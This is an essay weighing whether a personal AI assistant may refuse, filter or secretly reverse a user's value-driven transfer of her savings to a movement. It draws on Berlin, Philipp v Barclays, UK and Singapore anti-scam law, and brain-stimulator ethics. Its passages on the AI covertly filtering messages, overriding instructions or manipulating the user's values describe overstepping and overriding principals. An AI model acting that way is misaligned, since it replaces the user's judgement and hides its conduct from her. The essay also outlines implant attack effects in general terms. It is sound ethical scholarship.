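The political theorist Isaiah Berlin first gave *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969) as a lecture in 1958, when the Soviet Union claimed to be freeing people whom it also imprisoned. The essay distinguishes negative from positive liberty. A person has negative liberty to the extent that other people do not interfere with what she could otherwise do, and positive liberty to the extent that she is her own master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* compares negative liberty to the number of doors open to her, and positive liberty to going through the right doors for the right reasons. An AI that holds the only key to Ana's account clearly reduces her negative liberty, though its defenders would say that it does so to protect her positive liberty.

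Berlin thought positive liberty had a dangerous history. People who struggle with a passion often speak of a higher self that ought to rule and a lower self that ought to obey. Someone else may then claim to know what the higher self wants. At first he says only that another person would agree with him if she were wiser. Later he says that she already agrees deep down, whatever she says aloud. Once he believes this, he can ignore her actual wishes, and even use force against her, while claiming to set her free.

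Berlin accepted that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened, and that this may be for their benefit. He objected to the claim that they are then not being coerced at all. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses. In a 1962 television interview, reproduced on the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty* page, he accepted some reasons for controlling people but insisted that "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom".

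Ana's defenders say that the AI is carrying out her will by refusing her order, which is close to what Berlin warned against. The suggestion that a safe AI should answer to an idealised version of the human is closer still. The AI cannot ask the idealised Ana what she thinks, so it has to supply her opinions itself, and it can then dismiss the actual Ana's objections as irrelevant.

The defenders can reasonably reply that Berlin was criticising appeals to a self that nobody had ever met, whereas the old Ana existed four months ago. The AI has records of her paying for her nephew's school trip and writing affectionate messages to her family. Berlin would also have opposed the movement. In the same lecture he condemned "all thought control and conditioning" as a denial of what makes people human, so if Ana is a victim of conditioning, his argument is a poor reason to leave her to the movement.

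This reply makes the AI's guess about Ana better informed, but still a guess. The old Ana never had to decide what to do about the movement, so the AI must work out what she would have said. Berlin's remark about conditioning also applies to an AI that secretly tries to reverse her values with well-timed photographs and letters.

The AI can therefore heed his warning and still refuse, as long as it doesn't tell Ana that she doesn't really want to make the transfer. Saying that would deny that there is anything to justify. If the AI instead tells her, "I am going against what you want because I think someone has manipulated you," then she, her family or a court can ask whether the reason was good enough.

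### The duty to carry out instructions

Ana's AI acts on her behalf, so it can be compared to a human or corporate agent, which has a duty to follow instructions. *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), a UK Supreme Court case, is the leading English decision on how far a bank's duty extends when a third party has deceived its customer.

In 2018 a fraudster contacted Fiona Philipp and her husband, Dr Robin Philipp. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, he pretended to work for the Financial Conduct Authority, a regulator, in conjunction with the National Crime Agency. The couple came to believe that they had to move their money into "safe accounts". They went to a Barclays branch twice and instructed the bank to transfer a total of £700,000 from Mrs Philipp's account to the United Arab Emirates. On the first visit, Dr Philipp falsely told the cashier that he had dealt with the receiving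 company before. The bank phoned Mrs Philipp before each payment, and both times she confirmed that she had made the request and wanted to go ahead, so the bank made the payments and the money was lost.

Mrs Philipp sued Barclays, arguing that it should not have carried out her instructions if it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was defrauding her. As Guildhall Chambers' *Philipp v Barclays Bank plc [2023] UKSC 25* (2023) explains, she relied partly on the size and destination of the payments, which she said should have prompted the bank to make inquiries. The High Court gave judgment for the bank without a trial, and the Court of Appeal reversed that decision. The Supreme Court unanimously restored the High Court's judgment, but let Mrs Philipp continue with a separate claim that the bank had been too slow to try to recall the money.

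Lord Leggatt, who gave the only judgment, began from the contract between a bank and its customer. If the account is in credit and the customer gives a clear instruction to pay, the bank must pay promptly. Wedlake Bell's *Quincecare duty redefined* quotes him as saying, "This duty is strict." The wisdom and risks of the payment are the customer's concern. A bank that refuses to pay breaches its duty unless the two have expressly agreed otherwise.

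Mrs Philipp relied on an earlier case, Barclays Bank v Quincecare, in which the court recognised a duty to hold back a suspicious payment. Lord Leggatt explained that duty by the law of agency. A company director may have authority to sign cheques for the company, but he has no authority to steal from it, so if he orders a payment to himself, the company has not really authorised it. A bank can normally rely on the director's apparent authority, but if it has reasonable grounds to think he is committing fraud, it must check with the company before it pays. When the customer gives the instruction herself, there is no agent whose authority the bank could doubt. Mrs Philipp had been to the branch twice and confirmed the payments by telephone, so the bank knew what she had authorised.

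If the movement's chatbot had access to Ana's account and sent her AI an order in her name, the AI would be in the position of the bank in Quincecare and should check with her first. But Ana gives the order herself and confirms it when the AI asks, so the comparison with a bank that refuses a forged cheque does not apply. On Lord Leggatt's reasoning, an instruction is still the customer's own even if a third party deceived her into giving it.

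The fraudster deceived Mrs Philipp about facts. She wanted to keep her savings safe and would not have made the transfers if she had known they did the opposite, so a soft paternalist could easily justify a delay. Ana, by contrast, knows where her money is going and wants it to go there, because her values have changed. If a bank must obey a customer who is mistaken about what a payment will do, it is hard to see how an agent could have more freedom to refuse someone who is not mistaken.

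Defenders of the AI can object that Lord Leggatt was interpreting a bank's standard contract, which is a poor guide to what a personal assistant owes someone it has served for years. A bank handles huge numbers of payments and knows little about most of the people who make them. The judgment leaves room for this objection, since a bank and its customer could agree that the bank will not pay if it believes someone has tricked her. Ana could make a similar agreement with her AI. Without one, the case for obedience is strong, particularly if she chose to use an AI so that her instructions would be carried out.

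Lord Leggatt also said that regulators, government and Parliament should decide who bears the losses from this kind of fraud, known in the industry as authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Parliament had already legislated for compulsory reimbursement by the time of the judgment. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to refund eligible victims, whereas previously there was only a voluntary code. The sending and receiving firms share the liability, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) first set the maximum refund at £415,000 per claim, then lowered it to £85,000 in *APP scams maximum level of reimbursement* (2024).

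Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* lists card payments, international transfers and cryptocurrency among the scheme's exclusions. Mrs Philipp would have got nothing, because her money went abroad. Firms can also reject claims from customers who were complicit or particularly careless. The scheme seems to work well for the claims it covers. According to the PSR, the consultancy Frontier Economics estimated in an independent review published in 2026 that the scheme had reduced losses by £73 million a year, and found that firms were refunding 97% of claims within its scope.

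Separate regulations, also in force since October 2024, allow a firm to hold a payment for a few working days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the customer and needs time to investigate. The public seems willing to tolerate this, as a survey for the PSR (2025) found that UK consumers would accept slightly slower payments to keep their transactions safe.

These changes suggest that strict obedience left customers with more of the loss than lawmakers were willing to accept. But the reimbursement rules still treat the payment as authorised by the customer. They move the loss to the firms, giving them a reason to catch fraud earlier. The power to delay is temporary and depends on suspicion of fraud rather than doubts about the customer's values. Like Feinberg's allowance for factual errors, this power would support a short hold while Ana's AI checked whether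 the chatbot had lied to her, but not a longer one.

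## The view that it depends on what is blocked and when

People who take a middle position think the answer depends on what the AI blocks and when, while its defenders and critics argue mostly about the moment when Ana has ordered the transfer and the AI holds it back. If the AI blocks the chatbot's messages in the second week, it mainly restricts the movement, which loses its access to her. If it refuses the transfer after the third month, it restricts Ana, who can't use her money, or at least her assistant. If it tries to bring back her old values, it acts on her mind. On this view, the AI needs only a modest reason to block the messages and a much stronger one to hold the transfer, and it should not try to restore her old values without her agreement.

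### Three acts under four definitions

The table applies four definitions of paternalism to what the AI might do. It assumes that the AI acts only for Ana's good, that she has agreed to nothing in advance, and that any blocking or reversing is secret. "Yes" means the act is paternalistic. In Feinberg's column, only interference with a sufficiently voluntary choice counts as paternalistic.

| Act | Dworkin | Feinberg | Shiffrin | Quong |
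|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an influence | Yes (contested): she loses messages she wants, without consenting. | No (contested): the AI protects her from what the movement does to her. | Yes (contested): the AI decides for her whom she hears from. | Yes (contested): the AI expects her not to see through the chatbot. |
| Refusing an instruction | Yes (contested): she cannot use her own money. | Unclear (contested): it turns on how voluntary the gift is. | Yes (contested): the AI's judgement replaces hers about her savings. | Yes: the AI expects her to manage her own good badly. |
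| Reversing a change | Yes: secret influence interferes with her autonomy. | Yes (contested): the AI adds manipulation of its own. | Yes: what she values is hers to decide. | Yes: the AI doubts that she can recover by herself. |

The charge of paternalism is harder to deny when the AI reverses a third party's influence than when it blocks it. This gives the middle position some support, but perhaps less than its holders want, because three of the four definitions still count the secret filter as paternalistic.

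In the stimulator version, by contrast, if the AI shuts the attacker out before the new settings take hold, it takes away nothing Ana ever wanted and replaces no judgement she has made. Nobody can resist an electric current by reasoning, so the AI can block it without having a low opinion of her abilities. None of the four definitions would then clearly count the blocking as paternalism.

Dworkin's verdict on the refusal depends on whether the AI holds the only credentials, and Shiffrin's depends on whose judgement the AI replaces. Quong's verdict is firmer because it is based on the AI's motive, regardless of who gave Ana her values.

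The defenders might say that removing a foreign value doesn't override any of Ana's choices, so Feinberg could accept even a secret reversal. But if the AI secretly changed Ana's values back, her next decisions would have the same defect as the gift.

### Restricting the movement to protect Ana

Paternalism is direct when it restricts the people it protects, as a helmet law restricts riders, and indirect when it restricts one party for the good of another, as a ban on selling quack medicines restricts sellers to protect buyers. Blocking has the indirect form, since the filter stops the movement from reaching Ana without forbidding her anything.

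This difference matters most when A does not know what B is doing. Buyers who think the medicine works want a cure, so the ban deprives them only of a fraud. But suppose one buyer knows that it is useless and wants it anyway, perhaps because the ritual of taking it comforts her. The law still punishes only the seller, but she goes without the medicine, and the only reason is her own good. Because she consents to the sale, the objection to direct paternalism applies again.

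*Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention* (Parry 2017) gives the example of a boxer who has agreed to a match. He has no complaint about his opponent's punches, so a spectator may not hurt the opponent to protect him. If Ana had agreed to the movement's influence in the same way, the movement would not be wronging her, and the AI could not claim to be defending her against a wrong.

In the second week, though, Ana has agreed only to talk to a companion. She does not know that a movement runs it and wants to recruit her. Her consent does not cover the recruitment, just as a boxer's consent to a fight does not cover being hit with a glove that has a weight hidden in it.

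Ana's consent covers more once the AI has told her about the influence. People knowingly go to revival meetings or hire coaches to change their outlook. If Ana says that she knows the movement wants to recruit her and would like to hear it out, a filter restricts a willing listener as well as the speaker. The middle position therefore supports blocking most strongly while the influence is hidden. An AI that blocks it should tell her promptly, because otherwise it is relying on her ignorance when it could inform her.

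### When Ana refuses to be defended

Ana might instead resent the movement's tricks and still tell her AI not to intervene. She has then refused the AI's defence without consenting to the manipulation, which still wrongs her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) treats harming an attacker in defence of others as an intuitive exception to the rule against harming people. Parry asks whether that exception still holds when the victim refuses to be defended. In his main example, an aggressor is sawing through the cable of a lift to kill the man inside. A passer-by could shoot the aggressor, but the man in the lift is deeply committed to non-violence and tells her not to. Many philosophers think she must not shoot. She would wrong the man she saved, even though the bullet would hit only the aggressor, who has no right to complain. So Ana's AI cannot answer her by pointing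 out that it is acting only against the movement.

Parry explains the verdict by dividing the justification for defensive force into two parts. The aggressor has made himself liable to force, which removes the usual objection to harming him but gives nobody a reason to do so. The reason comes from the good of the victim, whose life the shot would save. Parry argues that people have a power over their own good that resembles their power over their property. When a person validly refuses a benefit, others can no longer cite it to justify what they do. Parry calls this the power of prudential exclusion.

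Two of his hospital cases show how this works. In the first, Bob refuses a lifesaving medicine on religious grounds. The doctor can give it only as a gas, and may not fill Bob's room with it to save his life. In the second, Dave, in the next bed, has agreed to take the gas and will develop a lifelong disability without it. The doctor may well be permitted to release it, even though Bob cannot move and will breathe it too. Dave's benefit is smaller than Bob's would have been, but it can still justify releasing the gas because Bob's refusal excludes only the benefit to himself.

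If Ana's refusal is valid, her AI cannot cite her future poverty as a reason to hold the transfer. It can still cite her nephew's need if he depends on her savings for medical treatment. His need would have to be serious enough to justify overriding her rights, and her family's disappointment would not be serious enough.

The philosopher Seth Lazar disagrees with this approach. He argues that a victim's life is valuable from everyone's point of view and that the victim cannot cancel this value by refusing defence, so third parties may still defend him. Parry replies that a refusal can defeat this value without cancelling it, by adding a new consideration, as an owner's wishes can settle what happens to a painting that everyone has reason to admire. He adds that Lazar's argument would also permit doctors to force a transfusion on a competent patient who refuses it on religious grounds.

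The AI might try to avoid the problem by saying it wants to stop an injustice, whatever the effect on Ana. Parry grants that a rescuer with this motive need not be acting paternalistically, but he doubts that the motive is a strong enough reason to use serious force. He imagines a bystander who can destroy only one of two falling rocks. The wind loosened the first, which will kill one person and break another's leg. A murderer pushed the second, which will kill someone else. Parry thinks the bystander should destroy the first rock, since it will do slightly more harm. If preventing a murder adds so little to the reasons for saving a life, then preventing a murder can hardly be enough by itself to justify killing somebody.

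He makes an exception for cases in which stopping the attacker would do the attacker very little harm. If a rescuer could save the man in the lift by spraining the attacker's wrist, preventing the injustice might be reason enough to do so, even against the victim's wishes. The benefit to the attacker of not committing a serious wrong might also be reason enough. Brownlee (2020), in *Acting Defensively for the Sake of Our Attacker*, goes further and argues that people have a duty, though not an absolute one, to defend a victim with non-debilitating force for the attacker's sake as well as the victim's.

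The exception seems to support an AI that blocks messages, because the movement loses little when a message fails to arrive, but Ana loses something too. Another of Parry's cases better matches Ana's loss. An enemy has poisoned a patient who competently refuses a transfusion, and the doctor could give it without the patient ever knowing. Giving it would undo an injustice without harming the poisoner at all, yet Parry thinks this hardly makes the treatment easier to justify. The exception therefore supports reporting the chatbot to the company that hosts it more than it supports reading and deleting Ana's messages.

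Reporting the chatbot also protects other people. In a second lift case, the aggressor threatens five people, four of whom refuse to be defended. Parry thinks the rescuer may still shoot, because saving the one who consents is enough to justify it. If the chatbot is also working on forty other users and some of them want protection, Ana's AI may help shut it down even though she refuses. But Bowen argues in *Humanitarian Intervention, Other Defense, and Consent* that even when enough people have consented to make a military intervention permissible, other people's refusal still affects how the interveners may fight. By similar reasoning, the AI might report the chatbot but keep Ana's private conversations out of the report.

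### When the movement produced the refusal

Only a valid refusal has these effects. The man in the lift must have enough information and must not be irrational or coerced. Parry leaves open what else validity requires, and notes that some philosophers would also discount a refusal that is inauthentic or made for immoral reasons. Refusal seems to him most clearly decisive when the attacker is partly excused, the threatened harm is not lethal, or the attacker and victim have a special relationship. Ana stands to lose money and family but not her life, and she regards the movement as her community, so these intuitions favour respecting her refusal.

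But perhaps the movement produced the refusal. Parry (2025), in *Intervention and Consent*, discusses this problem for whole countries. A refusal may carry no moral weight if it results from false beliefs, coercion or manipulation. He asks readers to imagine that most North Koreans reject outside help because they think their rulers have a divine right to rule. He finds it implausible that such a refusal could by itself make intervention wrong, since an oppressive ideology has produced it. Otherwise an oppressor could protect himself from intervention by indoctrinating his victims more thoroughly.

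Parry also says that telling oppressed people they are not competent to make decisions about their own lives seems deeply disrespectful, but that deferring to a tainted choice and leaving them to suffer may be even more so.

For Ana, much depends on how the movement produced the refusal. Suppose she refuses the AI's help because the chatbot told her that assistants like hers earn a commission on the savings they keep in the bank. The AI can show her that this is false and ask her again. Scammers already prepare people in roughly this way. Goh (2026), in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, told Singapore's Parliament that some coach their victims on what to say to bank staff. If her refusal expresses her new loyalty and rests on no false belief, the AI has nothing to correct. The remaining question is whether the loyalty is hers, and the AI's defenders and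 critics disagree about that.

Even if the refusal is invalid, the AI's action must be necessary and proportionate to the threat. Parry suggests that how much consent an intervention needs may depend on its type. The absence of a clear refusal might be enough when the abuses are extreme, the intervention adds little danger for the people at risk, and the interveners only stop the immediate harm. Explicit consent seems more appropriate when the abuses are less severe and the interveners plan to stay for years and rebuild the country's institutions. A two-week hold on the transfer is similar in scope to the limited intervention, though what Ana faces is much less extreme than mass atrocities. An effort to rebuild her values is more like the long intervention, and on this reasoning would need her explicit consent.

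Parry's argument does not justify treating Ana's silence in the second week as permission. She has refused nothing, but nobody has asked her. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient who has left no instructions because they cannot ask her. Ana is awake and reads her messages every day, so the AI can ask her.

### If Ana asked for it beforehand

Suppose Ana told her AI a year ago, "If I ever want to give most of my savings to a group I have just joined, wait thirty days and get me to talk to my sister first." When the AI now waits, it has her earlier consent, which matters to Dworkin, and it applies her judgement rather than its own, which matters to Shiffrin. On Quong's definition, doubt about how well she would decide in that situation matters, and Ana had that doubt before the AI did.

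Ana can object that she has changed her mind about the instruction as well. Parry reports an argument by the philosopher Massimo Renzo for giving weight to past decisions. A patient arrives in hospital unconscious, with a tattoo saying that he refuses blood transfusions, and it seems wrong to give him one. Renzo thinks a country could similarly agree by treaty to the conditions under which others may intervene if it later loses the ability to decide for itself. But unlike the patient, who cannot ask for blood, Ana is awake and asking for the transfer. Her old instruction therefore prevails only if her present refusal is invalid or her old values keep some authority over her new ones.

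The instruction is still useful to the AI because it settles practical terms, such as how long to wait and whom she should talk to. Without it, the AI would have to rely on what she would have agreed to, which Renzo also allows. Banks in Singapore offer a simpler version called Money Lock, which lets customers set aside part of their balance so that nobody can transfer it digitally. The customer chooses the sum herself, and the bank never has to decide whether her later wishes are authentic.

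Ana could also authorise reversal by asking her AI to try to win her back from any movement that recruits her. Mele's exception for people who arrange the bypassing themselves would then apply. She would need to be specific, because a vague request to "keep me as I am" would let the AI treat every new friend or change of opinion as an attack.

Ana might equally have said, "Never hold my money, whatever you think has happened to me." The movement would not have produced that refusal, because she would have given it before she met them. On Parry's account, the AI could not justify holding the transfer as being for her own good, even if it was certain that she had been better off before.

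### Singapore's restriction orders

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act lets the police order banks to suspend, for a limited time, the accounts and credit of someone who is about to willingly pay a scammer. Parliament passed the Act on 7 January 2025, and it came into force on 1 July, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025).

Sun (2025), the minister of state who introduced the bill, said in *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill* that victims had made the transfers themselves in 86% of the scams reported between January and September 2024, and that these cases accounted for 94% of the losses. One 64-year-old woman sent about S$400,000 over roughly two years to a man who said he worked on an oil rig and would marry her. She kept paying after her family and the police told her he was a scammer. Neither the police nor the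 banks had the legal power to stop her, and in England, Philipp v Barclays would have required her bank to make the transfers.

The police may issue a restriction order if two conditions hold, which Sun set out in her closing speech:

1. There is reason to believe that the person is likely to transfer money to a scammer, withdraw money to give to one, or draw on credit for a scammer's benefit.
2. The order is necessary to protect her, given the time the police need to talk to her and put other safeguards in place.

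Officers consider, for example, whether she is still in touch with the scammer, whether she has already paid him and whether she still believes him.

The police issue an order only as a last resort, after trying to persuade the victim, often with help from relatives. They may decide against an order if the victim accepts a milder safeguard. In Sun's example, a victim lets a trusted sibling monitor his transactions through a joint account. An order lasts for up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times, for up to 30 days each time. It must lapse after at most 180 days, even if the victim is still likely to pay.

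Meanwhile she can apply to withdraw a fixed sum for living expenses, and more if she can produce a bill, such as one for rent or medical care. She can also appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, but the order stays in force during the appeal. She might show him that she has accepted other safeguards or that the person she wants to pay is legitimate.

In terms of the three acts, the police refuse the victim's instruction and openly try to change her mind, with help from friends, relatives or counsellors. A restriction order leaves the scammer free to keep talking to her. It restricts only the person it protects, so if it is paternalism, it is direct paternalism. Some people in Singapore thought it was paternalistic. TRT World's *Singapore anti-scam law lets police freeze bank accounts* (2025) quotes law professor Eugene Tan as saying the law might be another sign of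 the "nanny state". Jamus Lim, an opposition MP, called the law a significant intrusion into private transactions but voted for it.

Another MP, Hazel Poa, suggested letting people opt out, because they have the right to decide how to use their own money. Sun disagreed, saying that the government was already balancing protection against autonomy by making the orders temporary and a last resort. If someone still pays scammers after the maximum period, she said, "the responsibility must lie with the individual."

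The lack of an opt-out is hard to reconcile with Parry's account. If a woman opted out before any scammer had contacted her, her refusal would be as free as most decisions people make about money. Sun did point out that families and sometimes the state have to support people who have lost everything, a reason that does not depend on the victim's own good. But that reason is much weaker for a wealthy person with no dependants, who cannot opt out either. The law can therefore override a valid refusal for up to 180 days, but after that it cannot override any refusal, even one that the scammer produced.

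The Act would probably not help Ana. It applies only if someone has dealt with the victim in order to commit an offence such as cheating. A movement that spends her money as she wants may not have cheated her, although it hid who ran the companion. The police are waiting for the victim to give up a false belief about the person she is paying, but Ana would still want to pay after learning the truth.

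### How often the police have used the power

Sun had expected the police to issue five to 10 orders a month, which implied at least 37 in the first seven and a half months after the Act came into force. Shanmugam (2026), in *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025*, reported that they had issued 12 by the end of that period, 15 February 2026. The police may have persuaded most victims without an order, or they may have been reluctant to use such a strong power. It is hard to tell which, because when Parliament debated the bill, the police were not counting how many victims they had approached or persuaded.

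Of the 12 orders, nine were still in force. The police had lifted one because they judged the person no longer at risk, and two had reached the limit of five extensions. Shanmugam did not say whether those two people then paid the scammers. Three finished orders are far too few to show whether such a delay changes people's minds, but half a year was not enough in two of them.

Ten of the 12 people asked for money for daily expenses, and the police approved their requests. They had to ask because the banks cannot easily let ordinary bills through while stopping everything else, and the government decided not to make that a priority. Ana's AI could easily pay her rent and let her buy what she likes while holding only the transfer to the movement, so it would have less excuse than a Singaporean bank for a complete freeze.

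Parliament passed a further anti-scam bill on 9 September 2026. The vote was unanimous, according to AsiaOne's *Bank account holders restricted for suspected scam mule activities* (2026). The bill keeps the main terms of restriction orders and only makes it easier for the police to find out whom they must notify about one. During the debate, Goh, who introduced the bill, gave no newer count of the orders and again rejected a request for partial restrictions.

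The bill's new powers mainly target the scammers' side. As Goh explained, the police can have an account disabled for up to 60 days if they suspect that someone will use it for a scam. They can also limit a person's access to services such as banking for up to three years if they suspect that he will use them to help scammers. Suspicion is not enough for an order against a victim, which requires reason to believe that she will pay and a finding that nothing milder will protect her. Singapore thus makes it easier to restrict the third party than the person under his influence, as the middle position recommends. The line between them is not always clear, though, because scammers also manipulate people into lending them their accounts, as MPs pointed out.

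The police use blocking far more often than refusal. Goh said that they had issued more than 70,000 directions to block websites in 2026 and had received only six requests to reconsider one. He took the low number of requests as a sign of accuracy, but it is weak evidence because scammers have little reason to complain. People who would have visited a blocked site may not know what they missed, just as Ana could not complain about a filter kept secret from her.

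## Whether it matters that another agent caused the change

Suppose Ana never met the chatbot, but a slow-growing tumour presses on the front of her brain, and over three months she becomes devoted to the movement, which she has read about in a newspaper. She gives her AI the same orders about her savings and her family, and she is just as calm. Nobody set out to change her, so these are not induced values, but she wants the same things as in the chatbot case and has as much to lose. If her AI may refuse when a movement produced her loyalty but must obey when a tumour did, the manipulator's involvement has to justify the difference, and it is not obvious how it does.

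A drug could also change what Ana wants. *Brainjacking* (2016), a review of brain implant security by Pycroft, Boccard and colleagues, describes compulsive gambling and hypersexuality as relatively common in people with Parkinson's disease, and links them especially to drugs called dopamine agonists. Chance could also change what Ana wants, for example if she picks up a pamphlet that a stranger left on a train, reads it several times and finds it convincing.

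Most people would probably want the AI to obey Ana in the pamphlet version, perhaps after checking that she is serious, and would hesitate in the tumour version. Neither version has a manipulator, so the relevant difference is most likely that only the pamphlet gave Ana reasons to think about. Comparing the tumour with the hacked stimulator, and the pamphlet with the chatbot, is a better way to find out what difference a manipulator makes.

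### Can a disease undermine autonomy?

Pugh and colleagues distinguish decisional autonomy, which is making decisions in light of one's own desires and plans, from practical autonomy, which is being able to carry out those decisions. On a non-relational account, either a disease or another person can undermine decisional autonomy, but on a purely relational account, only another person can. The legal scholars Bublitz and Merkel, whom they quote, take the relational view. In their view, a victim of manipulation loses autonomy because "someone else illegitimately infringed upon their rights", whether by false evidence, hypnosis, drugs or other means.

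A relational account would give Ana's AI a simple rule that never requires it to decide which desires are healthy. The AI could treat the attacker's changes to her stimulator as an attack on her autonomy, but it would have to treat the tumour's effects as part of her life. Pugh and colleagues find the account implausible because some people have irresistible sexual urges that they reject on reflection. Nobody has infringed these people's rights, yet they can plausibly say that they do not govern themselves when they act on the urges.

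This objection shows that a disease can undermine autonomy, but not that the tumour has undermined Ana's, since she doesn't reject her loyalty. To show that it has, her AI would need a historical account on which a tumour is an unacceptable origin for a desire. Mele's conditions would work, because they don't require a brainwasher. If the tumour bypassed Ana's capacities for control over her mental life and left her unable to shed the loyalty, she could be as badly off as Beth was after the brainwashing.

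Pugh and colleagues suggest a compromise. Autonomy can be undermined without another person's involvement, but undermining what republican political philosophers call freedom from domination requires another person. A slave whose kindly owner never gives him an order is still unfree, because the owner could give one at any moment. Ana may have lost as much decisional autonomy to the tumour as she would to the attacker, but only the attacker has power over her. Similarly, anyone with an implant that strangers could take over already lacks some freedom from domination, even if no stranger ever tries.

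### Alex, Carl and a patient who chose mania

To test these ideas, Pugh and colleagues invented three patients with brain stimulators. Alex has Parkinson's disease, and stimulation has greatly improved his movement. A malevolent third party gains control of the device and can stop the stimulation or change its settings. This robs Alex of practical autonomy, though it may not affect his decisions. An AI that restored the settings would be doing what Alex wants, and nobody would call that paternalism. The AI would also restore stimulation if the battery had failed, so the attacker matters only because he may come back.

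Carl also has Parkinson's disease, but stimulation makes him hypersexual, so he uses it only at home. An attacker switches it on while he is running errands in town, and Carl sexually harasses someone. The current and the urges are the same as at home, but this time Carl has not chosen the stimulation knowing what it will do. A software fault that switched the device on in town would have taken the same control away from him. So the difference between home and town is his consent, and an attacker is only one of the things that could override it.

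Afterwards Carl feels much as he did under stimulation, and he begins to doubt whether he is his "right self" and whether he can ever be responsible for what he does. Pugh and colleagues write that if such attacks became frequent and hard to detect, patients could no longer be sure that any of their actions had been autonomous. An unreliable device would raise some of the same doubts, but an attacker can also time the change to do Carl the most harm.

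A real case shows how much consent can justify. Leentjens and colleagues reported on a man with severe Parkinson's disease whose stimulator relieved his symptoms but made him manic, and the mania did not respond to treatment. While he was competent, his doctors asked whether he would rather keep the stimulation and be committed to a psychiatric ward, or give it up and spend the rest of his life in bed. He chose the stimulation. Pugh and colleagues compare this to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. The man gave up his ability to make competent decisions later to get what mattered most to him over his whole life.

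An AI that switched off his stimulator to restore his earlier state of mind would therefore overrule him, even though a device had plainly changed how he thought. But in agreeing to the mania, he did not agree to everything he might order while manic. If he told his AI to sell his house, the AI could reasonably wait, since he had accepted a life on a ward where other people would look after him.

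### Betty and her parents

Betty has severe anorexia and agreed to stimulation treatment. It seems to improve her eating, but she becomes reluctant to continue because she sees the anorexia as part of who she is. Her condition gets worse, and her parents wonder whether they could take control of the stimulator.

Suppose an AI guards Betty's device. If its rule is to stop anyone who tries to change her values without her consent, it will lock her parents out as firmly as it would a criminal. If its rule is instead to protect her from whatever has distorted her values, it may decide that anorexia has distorted them and help her parents brainjack her by letting them in.

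Pugh and colleagues do not settle the case, because the answer depends on the account of autonomy. Some would say that Betty's refusal rests on pathological values, and that we should respect the decisions she makes under stimulation. On an internalist account, if the stimulated Betty wants to eat and endorses that desire on reflection, the desire is her own. A historical account like Christman's can lead to the opposite answer, because Betty might object to how the stimulation produced her desire to eat but embrace the process that led her to refuse food. On a purely relational account, only her parents threaten her autonomy, because anorexia is not an agent. But that account treats a disease that may kill her as irrelevant to whether she is deciding freely.

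Betty's parents are not after her money, and they would probably say they want their daughter back, much as an AI that tried to restore Ana's old values would. If good intentions do not entitle Betty's parents to control her brain, they do not entitle the AI to work on Ana's mind either. If they do, a sincere movement could use the same excuse, since it may well believe it rescued Ana from a shallow life. Betty's parents can answer that she is in physical danger and that her illness may impair her competence, which doctors can assess. But this answer relies on facts about Betty's condition, not on her parents being the right sort of third party.

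Consent would again change the case, since Pugh and colleagues would not call it brainjacking if Betty had authorised her parents to control the device. They also discuss "closed-loop" stimulators, in which an algorithm decides when to stimulate. A patient who agrees to one replaces her own judgement with the algorithm's, and they ask whether this always respects her autonomy more than a benevolent person taking control without asking would. Betty's parents at least know her and can notice that she is unhappy, but she never agreed to let them decide.

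### What is still hypothetical

In 2018 Pugh and colleagues knew of no attack on a brain stimulator outside thought experiments. The public demonstrations involved other medical devices. Pycroft and colleagues recount how Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, bypassed the security of an insulin pump in 2011 with a cheap processor and a radio transmitter. Barnaby Jack then took control of a pump from 90 metres away, and showed that he could take potentially lethal control of an implanted defibrillator.

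More recent examples are similar. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*, a 2026 overview, describes a 2017 recall of pacemakers that outsiders could have accessed and modified, and a 2022 warning about insulin pumps that someone could have taken over wirelessly while pairing with other equipment was under way. *Mind the gap* (2025), on trials of implanted brain-computer interfaces, treats altering a user's behaviour through her neural activity as a real risk, and warns that most ethics boards have no cybersecurity expert to notice it. These examples are reasons to secure brain implants, but they don't show that anyone has used one to control a patient.

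An attacker who gained access to the stimulator would find some effects much easier to produce than others. He could turn the stimulation off without knowing anything about the patient. He could worsen many Parkinson's patients' motor symptoms by lowering the frequency from about 130 pulses a second to between five and ten. He would come closest to changing someone's values by stimulating the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, whenever the patient did what he wanted. Pycroft and colleagues think this may be feasible, but he would need continuous control over a long period and some way of watching the patient. Few patients have electrodes in that region. Even then he would be reinforcing behaviour, such as making payments, which is far short of giving Ana a set of convictions about a movement.

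Stimulation can affect personality without an attacker, but the evidence is mixed. In some case reports, mania, hypersexuality and compulsive gambling depended on which electrode contact was active. *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024) followed 49 Parkinson's patients and their care partners, whose ratings of the traits the patients most feared losing rose after surgery. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (2025), which asked patients to look back, 12 of 17 with stimulators said they had become less extraverted and 11 said they had become less conscientious. But 10 of 15 patients who had a drug pump instead also said they had become less conscientious, so electrodes in the brain may not be the explanation. Disease progression and patients' unreliable memories of their earlier selves could also contribute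 to these reports.

Patients and their families do not always notice the same changes. *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation* (2023) found that patients and caregivers gave similar personality ratings before surgery, but afterwards the caregivers reported a significant worsening while the patients' own ratings barely changed. Some families welcome the changes. The review *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* includes an interview study of 11 pairs of patients and caregivers, and for some of them the treatment seemed to restore the person from before the illness. If Ana's mother tells the AI that Ana is no longer herself, the AI should take her seriously, because Ana may be unable to see the change. But it should not assume that her mother is right about what the change means.

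These studies all concern mood, impulses and personality traits. They do not show that stimulation can make someone loyal to a particular cause, so the hacked version of Ana's case is useful for testing principles but a poor guide to what an AI will face soon.

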